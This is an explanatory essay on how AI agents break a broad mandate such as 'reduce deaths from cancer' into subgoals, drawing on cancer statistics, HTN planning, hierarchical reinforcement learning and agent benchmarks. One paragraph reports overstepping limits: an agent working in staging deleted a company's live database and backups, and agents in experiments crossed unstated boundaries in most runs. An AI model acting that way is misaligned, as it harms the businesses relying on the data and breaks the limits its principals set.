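# How an AI agent should handle a broad goal that bundles different problems

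## What makes a goal a bundle of problems

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It searches, writes and runs code, sends messages and operates other software. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The term "principal" comes from economics, where the principal-agent problem arises when the party doing the work has different motives from the party who assigned it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies this idea to AI and points out that an agent with no hidden motive can still go wrong, because its designers may have given it an imperfect or incomplete objective.

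A principal can give an agent a narrow task with strict specifications, or give it an objective and let it choose its own subgoals. Tomašev and colleagues call the second option open-ended delegation. The mandate is the broad goal in such a delegation, as the principal stated it. A subgoal is a narrower goal that the agent pursues to help achieve the mandate. A decomposition is the set of subgoals that replaces a goal, together with the rule for combining their results.

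A bundled goal is a mandate that covers several problems with different causes, methods or measures of success. The organisers of an experiment called the AI Village gave a group of agents one such goal, "reduce global poverty". Similarly, a health foundation might send an agent the sentence "reduce deaths from cancer as much as you can" and nothing else.

### One name for many diseases

The National Cancer Institute's *What Is Cancer?* lists more than 100 types of the disease. All of them involve cells that grow uncontrollably and spread, but they have little else in common. Carcinomas begin in the cells that cover the body's inner and outer surfaces. Leukaemias begin in the bone marrow and form no solid tumour that a surgeon could remove. The genetic changes behind a cancer may be inherited, or they may come from tobacco smoke, sunlight or copying errors as cells divide.

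Even cancer of a single organ may be several problems. *A Portfolio Approach to Accelerate Therapeutic Innovation in Ovarian Cancer* (Chaudhuri, Cheng et al., 2019) describes tumour subtypes so different that each may need its own treatment. PARP inhibitors, a newer class of drugs, work best in women with a mutation in one of the two BRCA genes, who account for only 15% of ovarian cancer diagnoses.

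The mandate can be divided by stage of intervention as well as by organ and subtype, since preventing a cancer, finding it early and treating it are different problems. The National Cancer Institute's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024) reports a modelling study of how many US deaths each kind of intervention averted between 1975 and 2020.

| Cancer | Deaths expected without the interventions | Deaths averted | What averted them |
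|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 9.2 million | 3.45 million | Tobacco control 98%, treatment 2% |
| Breast | 2.71 million | 1 million | Treatment about 75%, mammography about 25% |
| Colorectal | 3.45 million | 940,000 | Screening and removal of polyps 79%, treatment 21% |
| Prostate | 1.01 million | 360,000 | Screening 56%, treatment 44% |
| Cervical | 370,000 | 160,000 | Screening and removal of precancerous lesions 100% |

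These are statistical models' estimates of averages for one country, but the differences between the rows are far too large to be noise. The most effective measure against lung cancer was getting people to stop smoking, while for breast cancer it was better treatment.

Access to care is another problem, which the table does not list separately. A screening test prevents no deaths among people who never take it, and reaching them depends more on cost, distance and trust than on biology. The modelers suggest, for instance, letting women collect their own samples for human papillomavirus tests (HPV is a cause of cervical cancer).

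### Ambiguous, underspecified or bundled

Philosophers of language would call the foundation's sentence underspecified rather than ambiguous. "Bat" is ambiguous because it has two meanings, an animal and a piece of sports equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts this with a speaker who has three sisters in three cities and announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The phrase has a single clear meaning, but it is underspecified because it leaves out which sister, so the listener cannot tell where the speaker is going.

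Researchers who test AI agents draw a similar distinction. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls a request semantically ambiguous if it has several valid interpretations, each leading to a different but potentially complete answer. It calls a request underspecified if it lacks information the agent needs to succeed. One of its examples is "Write the summary" with no indication of the audience or length. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "underspecification" for both conditions and divides it into ambiguity and missingness.

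The cancer mandate has both faults, and it is a bundle besides.

The goal is ambiguous because "reduce deaths" could refer to the number of people who die of cancer or to the death rate, and the two can move in opposite directions. In Canada, the number of cancer deaths has kept rising although the mortality rates for most cancers peaked many years ago, according to *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years* (2024). An agent that works on the number when the foundation meant the rate has misread the goal.

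The goal is underspecified because it doesn't include a country, deadline or budget, and an agent can't infer these from the meaning of the words.

The goal is bundled because it covers lung cancer, breast cancer and all other cancers. The foundation did not use a general word to mean one particular cancer.

Ambiguity, missing detail, and bundling call for different responses. An agent facing an ambiguity has to work out which meaning the principal intended and drop the others. An agent that lacks a detail has to get it from the principal or the setting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, an order of filet mignon leaves open whether the meat should be cooked or raw, but a waiter knows to bring it cooked and a butcher knows to sell it raw. An agent with a bundle has to keep all the parts and divide the work. "Do you mean lung cancer or breast cancer?" is a bad question to ask the foundation,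 because the right answer is "both" and a hurried principal might pick one.

Before asking the principal anything, the agent can check whether a goal is a bundle by imagining that it offers the possible readings as alternatives. If the principal would choose one and discard the rest, the instruction is ambiguous, but if they would want all of them, it is a bundle.

The check matters because existing classifications can hide the difference. Huang and colleagues classify a broad goal with several reasonable interpretations as ambiguous. This suits their benchmark, where each task has one intended outcome that the broad wording obscures. In one task, they replaced a request for an exact line count with a request for a suitable summary, so narrowing the request again restores what the user wanted. But narrowing "reduce deaths from cancer" to one disease would lose most of what the foundation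 wanted.

Bundling problems into one goal also creates new gaps in the instructions. A campaign against smoking prevents deaths decades from now, whereas a better drug may prevent them next year. The foundation's sentence leaves out how much a later death should count relative to an earlier one, a question that would hardly have come up if the mandate had covered only one drug.

### Tests for a bundle

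An agent can tell whether a goal bundles several problems by checking whether its parts differ in their causes, the methods and expertise they need, and what counts as success.

Tobacco control and breast cancer treatment differ in all four respects. Tobacco control deals with an addictive product through taxes, law and help with quitting. It needs economists and campaigners, and its first visible success is a fall in the number of smokers, long before lung cancer deaths decline. Breast cancer treatment deals with tumours that already exist. It needs oncologists and clinical trials, and its measure of success is how long patients live after diagnosis. An agent that tracked only one of these measures would not know how the other effort was going.

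A large goal can still be a single problem rather than a bundle. Reading ten thousand slides of the same kind of tumour is a big job, but the same method, type of expert and measure of accuracy work for every slide.

A further test is whether progress on one part leaves the others untouched. This test is the most revealing because it can expose a split that the other comparisons miss. *Progress in cancer epidemiology* (La Vecchia, Negri and Carioli, 2021) estimates the cancer deaths avoided in the European Union between 1989 and 2021. For lung cancer, it reports 1,156,000 avoided deaths among men but no reduction among women, although the disease and the organ are the same. An agent that treated "lung cancer in Europe" as a single subgoal would have seen a good total and missed the lack of progress among women.

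None of these tests gives a sharp boundary. Some cancer drugs target a mutation and work in any patient who has it, wherever in the body the tumour started, so progress against one cancer can carry over to another. The mutation may then be a better dividing line than the organ. The parts can also interfere with each other, as when a screening programme finds more tumours and sends more patients to the same hospitals. An agent that separates the subgoals therefore still needs to note how they affect each other.

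An agent can also split a goal too far. The National Cancer Institute explains that every patient's cancer has its own combination of genetic changes. An agent that divided the goal by cause alone would therefore end up with one subgoal per patient. Tomašev and colleagues warn against confusing decomposition with "simple objective fragmentation", and want subgoals that make the work efficient and match what the available workers can do. An agent can reasonably stop splitting when one method, one kind of expertise and one measure serve the whole part.

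### How the parts combine

How much effort an agent should give each subgoal depends on how the subgoals' results combine into a result for the whole. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for goods that many people produce together. Under summation, the total is the sum of the contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, it equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the combined work of all the builders, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

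All three rules occur inside the cancer mandate.

Colorectal screening follows the weakest-link pattern, in which every part is needed. It prevents a death only if the person takes the test, the laboratory detects the warning sign and a doctor removes the polyp. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three work about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

A search for a drug against one tumour subtype follows the best-shot pattern, in which any one success is enough. If three candidates each have an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 49%. Drug developers use more careful calculations because real candidates often fail together.

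Results for different cancers add together. In the US figures, the averted deaths from lung, breast and colorectal cancer total 3.45 + 1.00 + 0.94 = 5.39 million. If the effort against colorectal cancer had achieved nothing, the total would still have been 4.45 million, because a failure in one part loses only that part's contribution.

The rule changes the best division of effort even when the subgoals stay the same. For example, suppose an agent has 12 weeks to spend on three subgoals, A, B and C. A week of work adds 6 points to the result for A, 3 points to B or 2 points to C. After six weeks on any one subgoal, each further week on it adds only 1 point.

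| Weeks on A, B, C | Results for A, B, C | If all are needed (smallest) | If any one suffices (largest) | If results add (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 12, 12, 12 | **12** | 12 | 36 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 42, 0, 0 | 0 | **42** | 42 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 36, 18, 0 | 0 | 36 | **54** |
| 4, 4, 4 | 24, 12, 8 | 8 | 24 | 44 |

If all three parts are needed, the agent should give the most time to C, where progress is slowest. If one success is enough, it should spend all its time on A. If the results are added together, it should work on A until the easy gains are gone, then move to B, and spend no time on C. An even split looks fair, and an agent might choose it by default, but it is not the best plan under any of these rules. The best plans under the other two rules score zero when all three parts are needed.

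The example assumes that the agent knows in advance what a week of work will produce. When success depends on chance, several attempts at a best-shot goal can be wiser than one, as the three drug candidates show.

The number of parts also affects how reliable the whole is. Varian studied teams whose members each bear their own costs, but he also worked out what a single planner would want from them, which is closer to the position of an agent dividing its own time. He found that when members have identical values and differing costs, adding people makes a system more reliable if their efforts add up and less reliable if the weakest link decides the outcome. An agent that adds steps to a screening programme should therefore expect more places for the programme to break, while adding another cancer to its list gives it one more chance to avert deaths, if it has the capacity for the work.

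As Varian notes, many real systems mix the rules. In the cancer mandate, the results of the separate programmes add up, but each screening programme depends on its weakest step and each drug search depends on its best candidate. The agent's decomposition therefore needs to specify which rule applies at each level.

### What a wrong reading costs

The most common mistake is probably to drop parts of the goal. Katrina Goddard, who co-led the US modelling study, said that many people may believe treatment is the main reason deaths from the five cancers fell. An agent that shared this belief in 1975 and narrowed the mandate to "find better treatments" would have done only the kind of work that averted about 1.2 million of the 5.94 million deaths.

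People neglect parts of a broad goal too, so an agent that copies existing priorities may neglect the same parts. In Canada, preventive measures and cheap screening tests have done the most to cut cancer mortality, yet *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years* describes prevention research as comparatively under-funded. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite a measure that adjusts US public funding for how deadly each disease is. By that measure, ovarian cancer received one-nineteenth as much as prostate or breast cancer.

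An agent may also mistake an easy part of the goal for the whole. The five cancers in the US study all have strategies for prevention, screening or treatment, but they account for less than half of all cancer deaths and don't include pancreatic or ovarian cancer. An agent could carry out every proven measure, truthfully report many lives saved, and never start on the diseases for which nobody has a good measure. In *Shooting for the Moon*, Banik, Ruan and colleagues estimate that current interventions can prevent only around 30% of cancer deaths in Canada by 2050, well short of the target of halving cancer mortality by that year.

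The principal may also have limits that it never wrote down. An agent could take "as much as you can" as a reason to screen everybody for everything. Screening produces false alarms, and it finds some tumours that would never have harmed the patient, who may then be treated unnecessarily. The US study did not count these harms, and neither would an agent that measured only deaths. The foundation would surely object to this plan, although nothing in its sentence forbids it.

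Agents already overstep in this way on much more modest tasks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The instruction did not enforce that limit, and the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on it. In the paper's experiments with incomplete instructions, agents that acted crossed at least one such boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the system. Checking whether the task was completed may not catch this. Huang and colleagues found that unclear constraints barely reduced task completion, while compliance with the constraints fell by 73 percentage points.

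## Splitting a goal into subgoals with hierarchical planning

An agent that has recognised a bundled goal still has to turn it into tasks it can start on. Planning researchers have studied this step since the 1970s as hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. An HTN planner repeatedly breaks large tasks into smaller ones until only actions that the agent can carry out directly remain. In *UMCP*, Erol, Hendler and Nau defined a precise algorithm for this process and proved its guarantees.

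Most of this theory concerns planners that split tasks using methods from a library written by people. An agent built on a language model usually makes up its own methods, but the theory is still useful because it identifies what must be true of a split before anyone can rely on it.

### The planning procedure

A primitive task is an action the agent can carry out directly, such as ordering test kits. A compound task, such as running a screening programme, takes several actions. A method describes one way of doing a compound task by listing the subtasks and the constraints on them, such as which must come first and which facts must stay true between one subtask and the next.

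A method can also have preconditions, and its author has to decide how the planner should treat each one. Erol and colleagues distinguish conditions that the planner must bring about from conditions that it only has to check. Suppose a vaccination method requires doses in stock, and there are none. If the author made this condition a subtask, the planner will look for a way to get doses. If the author made it a check, the planner will drop vaccination and try something else.

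With a task, a library of methods and a description of the world, the planner repeats a short loop:

1. If only primitive tasks remain, resolve any conflicts among them and return the plan.
2. Otherwise, pick a task that is not primitive and choose a method for it.
3. Replace the task with the method's subtasks.
4. Look for conflicts between the tasks now in the plan, and choose a way to resolve them, such as putting one task before another.
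5. Go back to step 1.

When the planner reaches a dead end, it backtracks, which means it returns to an earlier choice and tries another option. Erol and colleagues call the routines that look for conflicts "critics". Critics run after every replacement because finding a conflict early keeps the planner from working out the details of a plan that will fail.

Suppose the foundation's agent is planning cervical cancer work in one district, with a single team of nurses for ten weeks. Its library has two methods, which are to vaccinate girls against HPV or to screen women and treat those with precancerous lesions. The vaccination method requires doses in stock, and there are none. For screening, collecting samples takes the nurses eight weeks. Treatment can happen in village clinics, which takes the same nurses another four weeks, or in a hospital, where the hospital's doctors do the work and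 the nurses spend one week arranging transport. These figures are invented. The basic formalism doesn't model durations, but the planner can represent the ten weeks as ten slots that tasks use up.

| What the planner does | Tasks in the plan afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starts with the compound task | Reduce cervical cancer deaths |
| Tries vaccination, finds no doses in stock and rejects the method | Reduce cervical cancer deaths |
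| Chooses screening and treatment | Collect samples, test them, treat lesions |
| Chooses village clinics for the treatment | Collect samples, test them, treat lesions in clinics |
| Finds that collection and treatment need the same nurses, and puts treatment after collection | Same tasks, now in a fixed order |
| Counts 8 + 4 = 12 weeks against the 10 available, and backtracks | Collect samples, test them, treat lesions |
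| Chooses the hospital, which brings the total to 8 + 1 = 9 weeks | Collect samples, test them, arrange transport, treat in hospital |

The last row contains only primitive tasks and no conflicts, so the planner returns it.

The plan includes no vaccination, although the foundation would presumably like the girls protected as well. The planner worked correctly, because methods for the same task are alternatives and it needs only one. If an author lists the parts of a bundle as alternative methods, the plan will include only one of them. To include them all, the author has to make them subtasks of a single method.

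That creates a different difficulty, because a plan must include every subtask of the methods it uses. If the library had no workable method of screening for colorectal cancer, the planner would report failure for the whole cancer mandate, even though the other programmes could still avert deaths. Basic HTN planning can therefore express the weakest-link rule (through subtasks) and the best-shot rule (through alternatives), but it cannot express a sum. An agent whose subgoals add up has to plan them separately, or include methods that leave a part out and compare the resulting plans by how much good each would do.

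### What soundness and completeness guarantee

Erol and colleagues proved that their algorithm is sound, meaning that any plan it returns accomplishes the task, and complete, meaning that if it reports failure, no plan exists.

The proofs of both guarantees assume that every method in the library is correct. Erol and colleagues count a method as correct only if every plan that accomplishes its subtasks also accomplishes the task the method replaces. If the method for "screen and treat" left out the treatment, the theorem would still be true, but the planner would return a plan in which nurses collect samples, a laboratory tests them and no woman gets treated.

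Completeness has the same limit. When a complete planner reports that no plan exists, it means only that none can be built from the methods it has. In a district where women live too far from a clinic, a planner without a method for self-collected samples would report failure even though a plan using them exists.

Standard HTN planning does little to catch a bad method, because a compound task is just a name, with no description a program could check a method against. *More than a Name*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, surveys versions in which the modeler also states each compound task's preconditions and effects, which every method for that task has to fit. The weakest rule it discusses requires each stated effect to appear somewhere among the subtasks. If the stated effect of "staff the district" is that the district has a trained nurse, a method that trains a nurse and then transfers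 her to the capital passes this rule.

A stricter rule, adapted from work by Biundo and Schattenberg, requires the effect to hold when the subtasks have finished, which rules the transfer out. This rule can still miss problems, because some subtasks may themselves be compound, and their eventual actions can have side effects that their descriptions omit. All of these rules compare a method with a written description of the task. Checking whether that description matches what the principal wanted requires separate tests.

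### Performing tasks and reaching states

HTN planners also differ from most other planners in what counts as success. *An Introduction to Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Planning* (Bercher and Höller, 2018) gives three conditions for a solution, none of which requires a particular outcome. The plan must come from applying the library's methods to the initial task, it must contain only primitive tasks, and the agent must be able to execute those tasks in some order.

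Erol and colleagues illustrate the difference with a house. Buying one would achieve the state of "having a house" but would not accomplish the task of "building a house". Some tasks are awkward to express as states. A round trip to New York ends where it began, so a planner that checked only the final state could meet the goal without making the trip.

In a hierarchical goal network, each node is a condition to make true, and methods split it into further conditions. The agent can satisfy a condition with any available actions, including those that no method mentions, so a gap in the method library is less of a problem. For example, if the subgoal is "every woman aged 30 to 49 in the district has had a test", an agent without a method for remote villages can still work out that it could post the kits.

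This freedom also removes a safeguard. Suppose a screening method lists three subtasks: ask for consent, take the sample and send it to the laboratory. An HTN planner that uses the method can't leave out consent, but an agent that only has to reach the state "every woman has had a test" can skip it unless the description of that state includes consent.

The cancer mandate needs a task description to control how the agent works, as well as a state description to control the outcome, because the foundation would object to some ways of reducing deaths. A refinement is a more detailed goal or plan that achieves its parent and permits nothing its parent forbids, so the agent has to check both the steps and the outcome to tell whether a plan is a refinement.

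Planners can combine the two. *Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks*, by Zhang and Bercher, uses a formalism in which a plan must come from the methods and also end in a state that satisfies a stated goal. For the foundation's agent, this would mean following an approved screening procedure and then checking that women with lesions were treated.

### When an abstract plan has no workable details

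The village-clinic plan looked fine until the planner counted the weeks of nurses' work. An agent that splits a broad goal will often run into this problem, because it has to commit to an outline before it knows the details.

Two properties describe how well an abstract plan predicts what is possible. The first, the *upward solution property*, holds if an abstract solution exists whenever a detailed one does. An agent that finds no abstract plan can then give up without looking at the details. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) points out that the abstract and detailed plans need not be related. For example, the abstract plan might be vaccination when the only workable detailed plan is screening.

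*The downward refinement property* holds if the agent can fill in the details of every abstract solution without going back to change it. The cervical cancer example lacks this property because "screen, then treat in village clinics" is a valid abstract solution with no workable details. Bacchus and Yang found in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* that hierarchies help most when the property holds, but that real problems often lack it.

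Bacchus and Yang analysed what happens when each abstract plan has only some probability of working out. If the probability is one in four, for instance, and the plans are independent, the agent will try four on average to find one that works. They found that planning abstractly first speeds up the search considerably when the probability is very high or very low, but may not help in between. A likely reason is that good abstract plans rarely fail and hopeless ones fail early, whereas a middling one can take a lot of work before it fails.

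A designer can build a hierarchy in which outlines are reliable. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) starts with a high-level and a low-level description of the same agent, and a mapping from each high-level action to a low-level program. The abstraction is sound if, roughly, whatever can happen in one description has a counterpart in the other. The agent can then plan an outline at the high level and carry out each step at the low level without revising the outline.

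The foundation's agent produced an outline that failed because "treat in village clinics" had no staffing requirement. If each high-level option had listed the nurse-weeks it needed, the agent would have rejected the clinics before working out any details. Programmes for different cancers, at a higher level of the plan, may also compete for the same oncologists or laboratory. An agent that splits the mandate should therefore estimate, even roughly, the shared staff, money and equipment each subgoal needs.

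### How hard the search can get

HTN planning is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. It is semi-decidable, so a systematic search will eventually find a plan if there is one but may run forever if there isn't. This is consistent with the completeness theorem, which covers only the cases in which the planner stops and reports failure.

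Undecidability comes from recursion and interleaving together. A recursive method includes the original task among its subtasks, as when "screen the remaining villages" becomes "screen one village, then screen the remaining villages". Interleaving means the steps of one task can fall between the steps of another. Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, identify interleaving as the main cause of undecidability.

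Researchers have found restrictions that make it decidable whether a plan exists. Zhang and Bercher list the main results on how the computation needed to decide this grows in the worst case.

| Restriction | Complexity | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | No algorithm answers every case |
| At most one compound task in each list of tasks | ACKERMANN-complete | Decidable, but the cost outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials |
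| Only the final subtask can lead back to the original task | EXPSPACE-complete | Memory grows exponentially |
| No recursion | NEXPTIME-complete | Exponential time, even for a machine that always guesses the right choice |
| All subtasks in a fixed order | EXPTIME-complete | Time grows exponentially |
| At most one compound task in each list, always last | PSPACE-complete | As hard as planning without a hierarchy |

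Tang and Bercher considered two small changes to the restriction in the last row of the table. One exempts the initial list of tasks, and the other lets the compound task come first in some lists and last in others. They found that neither change alone makes the problem harder, but both together make it undecidable again.

These results cover the worst cases, and a plan for one district's screening programme is unlikely to be one of them. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) has a result much closer to the situation of an agent with a bundle. It considers networks that contain only primitive tasks, so nothing remains to be split. The basic planning questions can be answered in polynomial time if the tasks form a single chain, but they are NP-hard if the tasks form a collection of separate chains, which means that no fast general method is known and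 probably none exists.

A decomposed cancer mandate looks very much like a collection of separate chains of steps, one for each programme. No rule puts a step of one chain before a step of another, but the chains still change the same world and draw on the same staff, so the agent has to work out how to interleave their steps. It can avoid much of this work by giving each programme its own team and budget, or by finishing one programme before it starts the next. Either choice makes planning easier but may lead to more deaths if it leaves staff idle.

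Hierarchy also makes a plan harder to check. According to Bercher and colleagues, a program can check a plan without a hierarchy in time proportional to the plan's length. In HTN planning, it must also establish that the methods could have produced the steps from the initial task, which is NP-complete even under several restrictions. A reviewer can therefore check an agent's plan more easily with a record of which method the agent used at each point than with the final list of actions alone.

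### When the best solution to a part makes the whole worse

So far, any plan that worked was good enough. An agent told to reduce deaths "as much as you can" also has to find a good plan, and splitting the goal can make that harder even if every subgoal is reasonable and the agent achieves each one perfectly.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward or the smallest penalty. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, it learns a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each subtask. A solution is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask on its own, given the policies of the subtasks below it. It is *hierarchically optimal* if the overall result is the best that the hierarchy allows.

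Suppose a robot has to reach a charging station outside the room it is in, and its hierarchy has the subtask "leave the room". The near exit is 2 steps from the robot and 10 steps from the charger, while the far exit is 4 steps from the robot and only 3 from the charger.

| Exit | Steps to leave the room | Steps from there to the charger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | **2** | 10 | 12 |
| Far | 4 | 3 | **7** |

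The recursively optimal solution uses the near exit because it is 2 steps away rather than 4, and the subtask ignores what happens afterwards. The hierarchically optimal solution uses the far exit and takes 7 steps in total instead of 12. More practice at leaving the room won't help the robot, because it already does that as well as possible.

Recursively optimal policies are still easier to reuse. Because such a policy ignores what comes next, the robot can learn it once and use it whenever it has to leave that room. By contrast, a hierarchically optimal policy has to change whenever the charger moves.

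The designer can often get the better result by giving each way of finishing the subtask a penalty for its effect on the rest of the plan. If the penalty is 10 for the near exit and 3 for the far exit, the totals are 12 and 7, so the robot chooses the far exit. The designer has to estimate these penalties, but a rough estimate may be enough. Here the robot would still choose correctly if the near exit's penalty were as low as 6.

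A hierarchically optimal plan is only the best of the plans that the hierarchy allows. If the room also had a window 1 step from the robot and 2 steps from the charger, the best route would take 3 steps, but a robot whose subtask was "leave by one of the doors" would never find it.

The same numbers could apply to a screening programme. Posting test kits might take the nurses 2 weeks, but tracing the women who tested positive might then take 10. Inviting women to a clinic might take 4 weeks, with only 3 more for follow-up because the clinic already has their contact details. An agent with the subgoal "test every woman as quickly as possible" would post the kits and take 12 weeks in total instead of 7.

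### Planners that write their own methods

An agent based on a language model rarely has a library of methods. It gets a goal in ordinary language and writes a list of subgoals based on what it learned in training about how people do such things. This removes the worst limitation of the older planners, since no one has to foresee every task. But the soundness theorem no longer gives any guarantee, because it assumes correct methods and nobody has checked the ones the model uses.

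*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviews techniques that give language models more computation while they answer. Many of these techniques split a problem into subtasks, and the paper reports that a model may skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones. In HTN terms, a method that skips a necessary subtask is incorrect, like the screening plan without treatment. An irrelevant subtask usually does less harm, but it uses time and staff that another part of the plan may need.

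The review also describes two kinds of tree that are easy to confuse. In one, the branches are competing solutions, and the agent follows one and discards the rest. In the other, the branches are parts of a single answer, and the agent has to combine them all. Most of the tree-based techniques in the review build the first kind. An agent that applied one of these techniques to a bundled goal might treat tobacco control and breast cancer treatment as rival answers and prune the one that looked weaker.

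As a compromise, people can write the outline and let the model fill in the details. Yang and colleagues contrast this hybrid with decompositions written entirely by people, which are more predictable and can include checks for the model's known weaknesses, but can't adapt to an unusual case. The hybrid seems to suit the cancer mandate fairly well. An expert could make sure that the top level includes prevention, early detection and treatment, since an omission there would do the most harm, and leave each district's plan to the agent.

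Backtracking also can't undo everything once an agent acts while it plans. An HTN planner that drops the village clinics from its plan loses only computing time. If an agent has sent the nurses to the villages, it can still change its plan, but the weeks already spent are lost. Actions that are hard to undo therefore need more planning than a language model's first list of subgoals provides.

### Measurements on phone tasks

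In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting a task improves an agent's results. They used AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 phone apps such as calendars and expense trackers. Most of the team work for Minitap, which makes the system they tested.

The system divides the work among five agents, each using a language model. One splits the goal into an ordered list of subgoals, and does so again if a subgoal fails. The others keep track of the subgoals, record what is on the screen, decide what to do next and turn the decisions into taps and typing. The system also checks its work, for example by reading typed text back from the phone. The team ran an early version on 90 of the tasks, twice each, and compared it with two single agents, one with nearly all of these checks and one with none. They then repeated the comparison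 on MobileMiniWoB++, a set of short tasks on simple web pages.

| Version | AndroidWorld, 90 tasks | MobileMiniWoB++, 62 short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents with checking mechanisms | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| One agent with checking mechanisms | 53.3% | 78.2% |
| One agent without them | 41.7% | 50.0% |

Removing the decomposition lowered success on AndroidWorld by 26.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 35.6). On the short tasks, the single agent without decomposition did 8.1 points better than the five agents with it, but this difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 18.5 points better to 2.4 points worse. Decomposition brought no clear gain there, and it raised the cost from $0.38 to $0.63 per task.

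The 26-point gain may come from the list of subgoals, the division of labour, or both, because the single agent had neither. The experiment can't separate the two effects, so a single agent that wrote its own list of subgoals might have kept much of the gain or very little.

The reason for the gain is also unclear. The team divided the work so that each agent could concentrate on the information it needed rather than a long history. But by the team's classification, only 12 of the simplest single agent's 105 failures involved losing track of completed steps or acting on an outdated screen. Even if decomposition had prevented all 12, success over the 180 runs would have risen by less than 7 percentage points. The classification is rough, because the two language models that proposed the labels often disagreed and a team member had to settle 36 cases. Still, much of the gain probably came from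 something else, perhaps the extra model calls or having one agent review another's claim to have finished.

Public results on the same benchmark also suggest that decomposition helps, but they are weaker evidence. In November 2026, several multi-component systems had reported scores of 100% on AndroidWorld, while the best single model scored 80.2%. These systems use different underlying models, and most of the scores come from a single attempt, so the gap can't be credited to decomposition. Favreau and colleagues' improved system averaged 98.0% on new versions of the tasks, but they did not repeat the comparison with a single agent, so it is unclear how much decomposition still contributes at that level.

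Yang and colleagues consider it an open question when a model should split a problem and how finely. The phone results suggest that length matters, since splitting helped on tasks that ran through whole apps but not on tasks that fit on one screen. A mandate that would take years is presumably more than long enough for splitting to help. But each AndroidWorld task has one outcome that a program can check, so the benchmark doesn't show whether agents can split a bundle of different problems well.

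Another result makes that assumption risky. When every agent except the decision-maker was switched to a much smaller model, so that the small model wrote the subgoals, the success rate was 79.4%, compared with 78.9% before. When the decision-maker was given a small model too, success fell to 10.0%. On a phone, the subgoals are mostly obvious (open the calendar, find the event, change the date) and the hard part is carrying them out. With a goal like "reduce deaths from cancer as much as you can", choosing the subgoals is itself hard, and carrying out the chosen ones well can't make up for a missing one.

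## Deciding when to ask the principal

The foundation could tell the agent whether it has chosen the right subgoals, but every question takes time and attention that the foundation hoped to save by delegating. The agent can't ask about everything that "reduce deaths from cancer as much as you can" leaves open, and most of those gaps don't affect the work.

### Drafting a plan before asking

An agent can decide what to ask by drafting a decomposition and checking whether different answers would change it. Suppose the draft divides the foundation's money among tobacco control, screening and treatment. If the foundation counts only deaths averted in the next ten years, most of the tobacco money should go elsewhere, because most of the benefits of tobacco control would come later. The agent should therefore ask about the time horizon, but it doesn't need to ask whether the foundation wants monthly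 or quarterly reports, because the answer wouldn't change the subgoals.

Pu and colleagues used a similar test to build their benchmark, which removes information from complete instructions. A language model rated each piece of information for criticality (whether the task would fail without it) and guessability (whether an agent could infer it from the context), scoring each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The piece's priority was criticality × (1 − guessability). An agent could score the gaps in its own instructions the same way. The time horizon would score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The currency of the budget is just as critical but easy to guess, so it would score 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

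A draft also lets the agent ask better questions than "What are your priorities?" For example, it can ask whether the foundation would accept spending a third of its money on reducing smoking, even though few of the deaths prevented would be in this decade.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information (VOI) is how much better the agent expects to do if it gets an answer before acting. If *m* stands for what the principal might mean, *a* for a plan, and V(*a*, *m*) for the value of that plan under that meaning, then

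VOI = Σₘ P(*m*) × maxₐ V(*a*, *m*) − maxₐ Σₘ P(*m*) × V(*a*, *m*)

In the first term, the agent learns the meaning and then picks the best plan for it, while in the second it has to pick a single plan before it knows the meaning.

A truthful answer never makes the agent's choice of plan worse in expectation, so only the downsides of asking limit how much it should ask. Pu and colleagues name three: asking interrupts the principal, makes the agent wait, and loses trust if the agent does it too often. The agent should ask when the value of information exceeds the sum of these downsides. Pu and colleagues leave the full calculation to future work. Lost trust is especially hard to put in the same units as averted deaths, but the agent can still use rough numbers to judge when a question is worth asking.

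Suppose the foundation works in two countries but the mandate is for only one of them. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the foundation's home country and 0.3 to the partner country. Work in the right country is worth 100, and work in the wrong one is worth 20 because some of the research and training materials carry over.

| What the agent does | Home country meant (0.7) | Partner country meant (0.3) | Expected value |
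|---|---|---|---|
| Works in the home country | 100 | 20 | **76** |
| Works in the partner country | 20 | 100 | **44** |
| Asks first | 100 | 100 | **100** |

The answer is worth 100 − 76 = 24, which is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong (0.3) times the value lost if it is (80). If the agent were 95% sure of the home country, the answer would be worth only 0.05 × 80 = 4. If work in the wrong country were harmful, with a value of −50, the answer would be worth 0.3 × 150 = 45.

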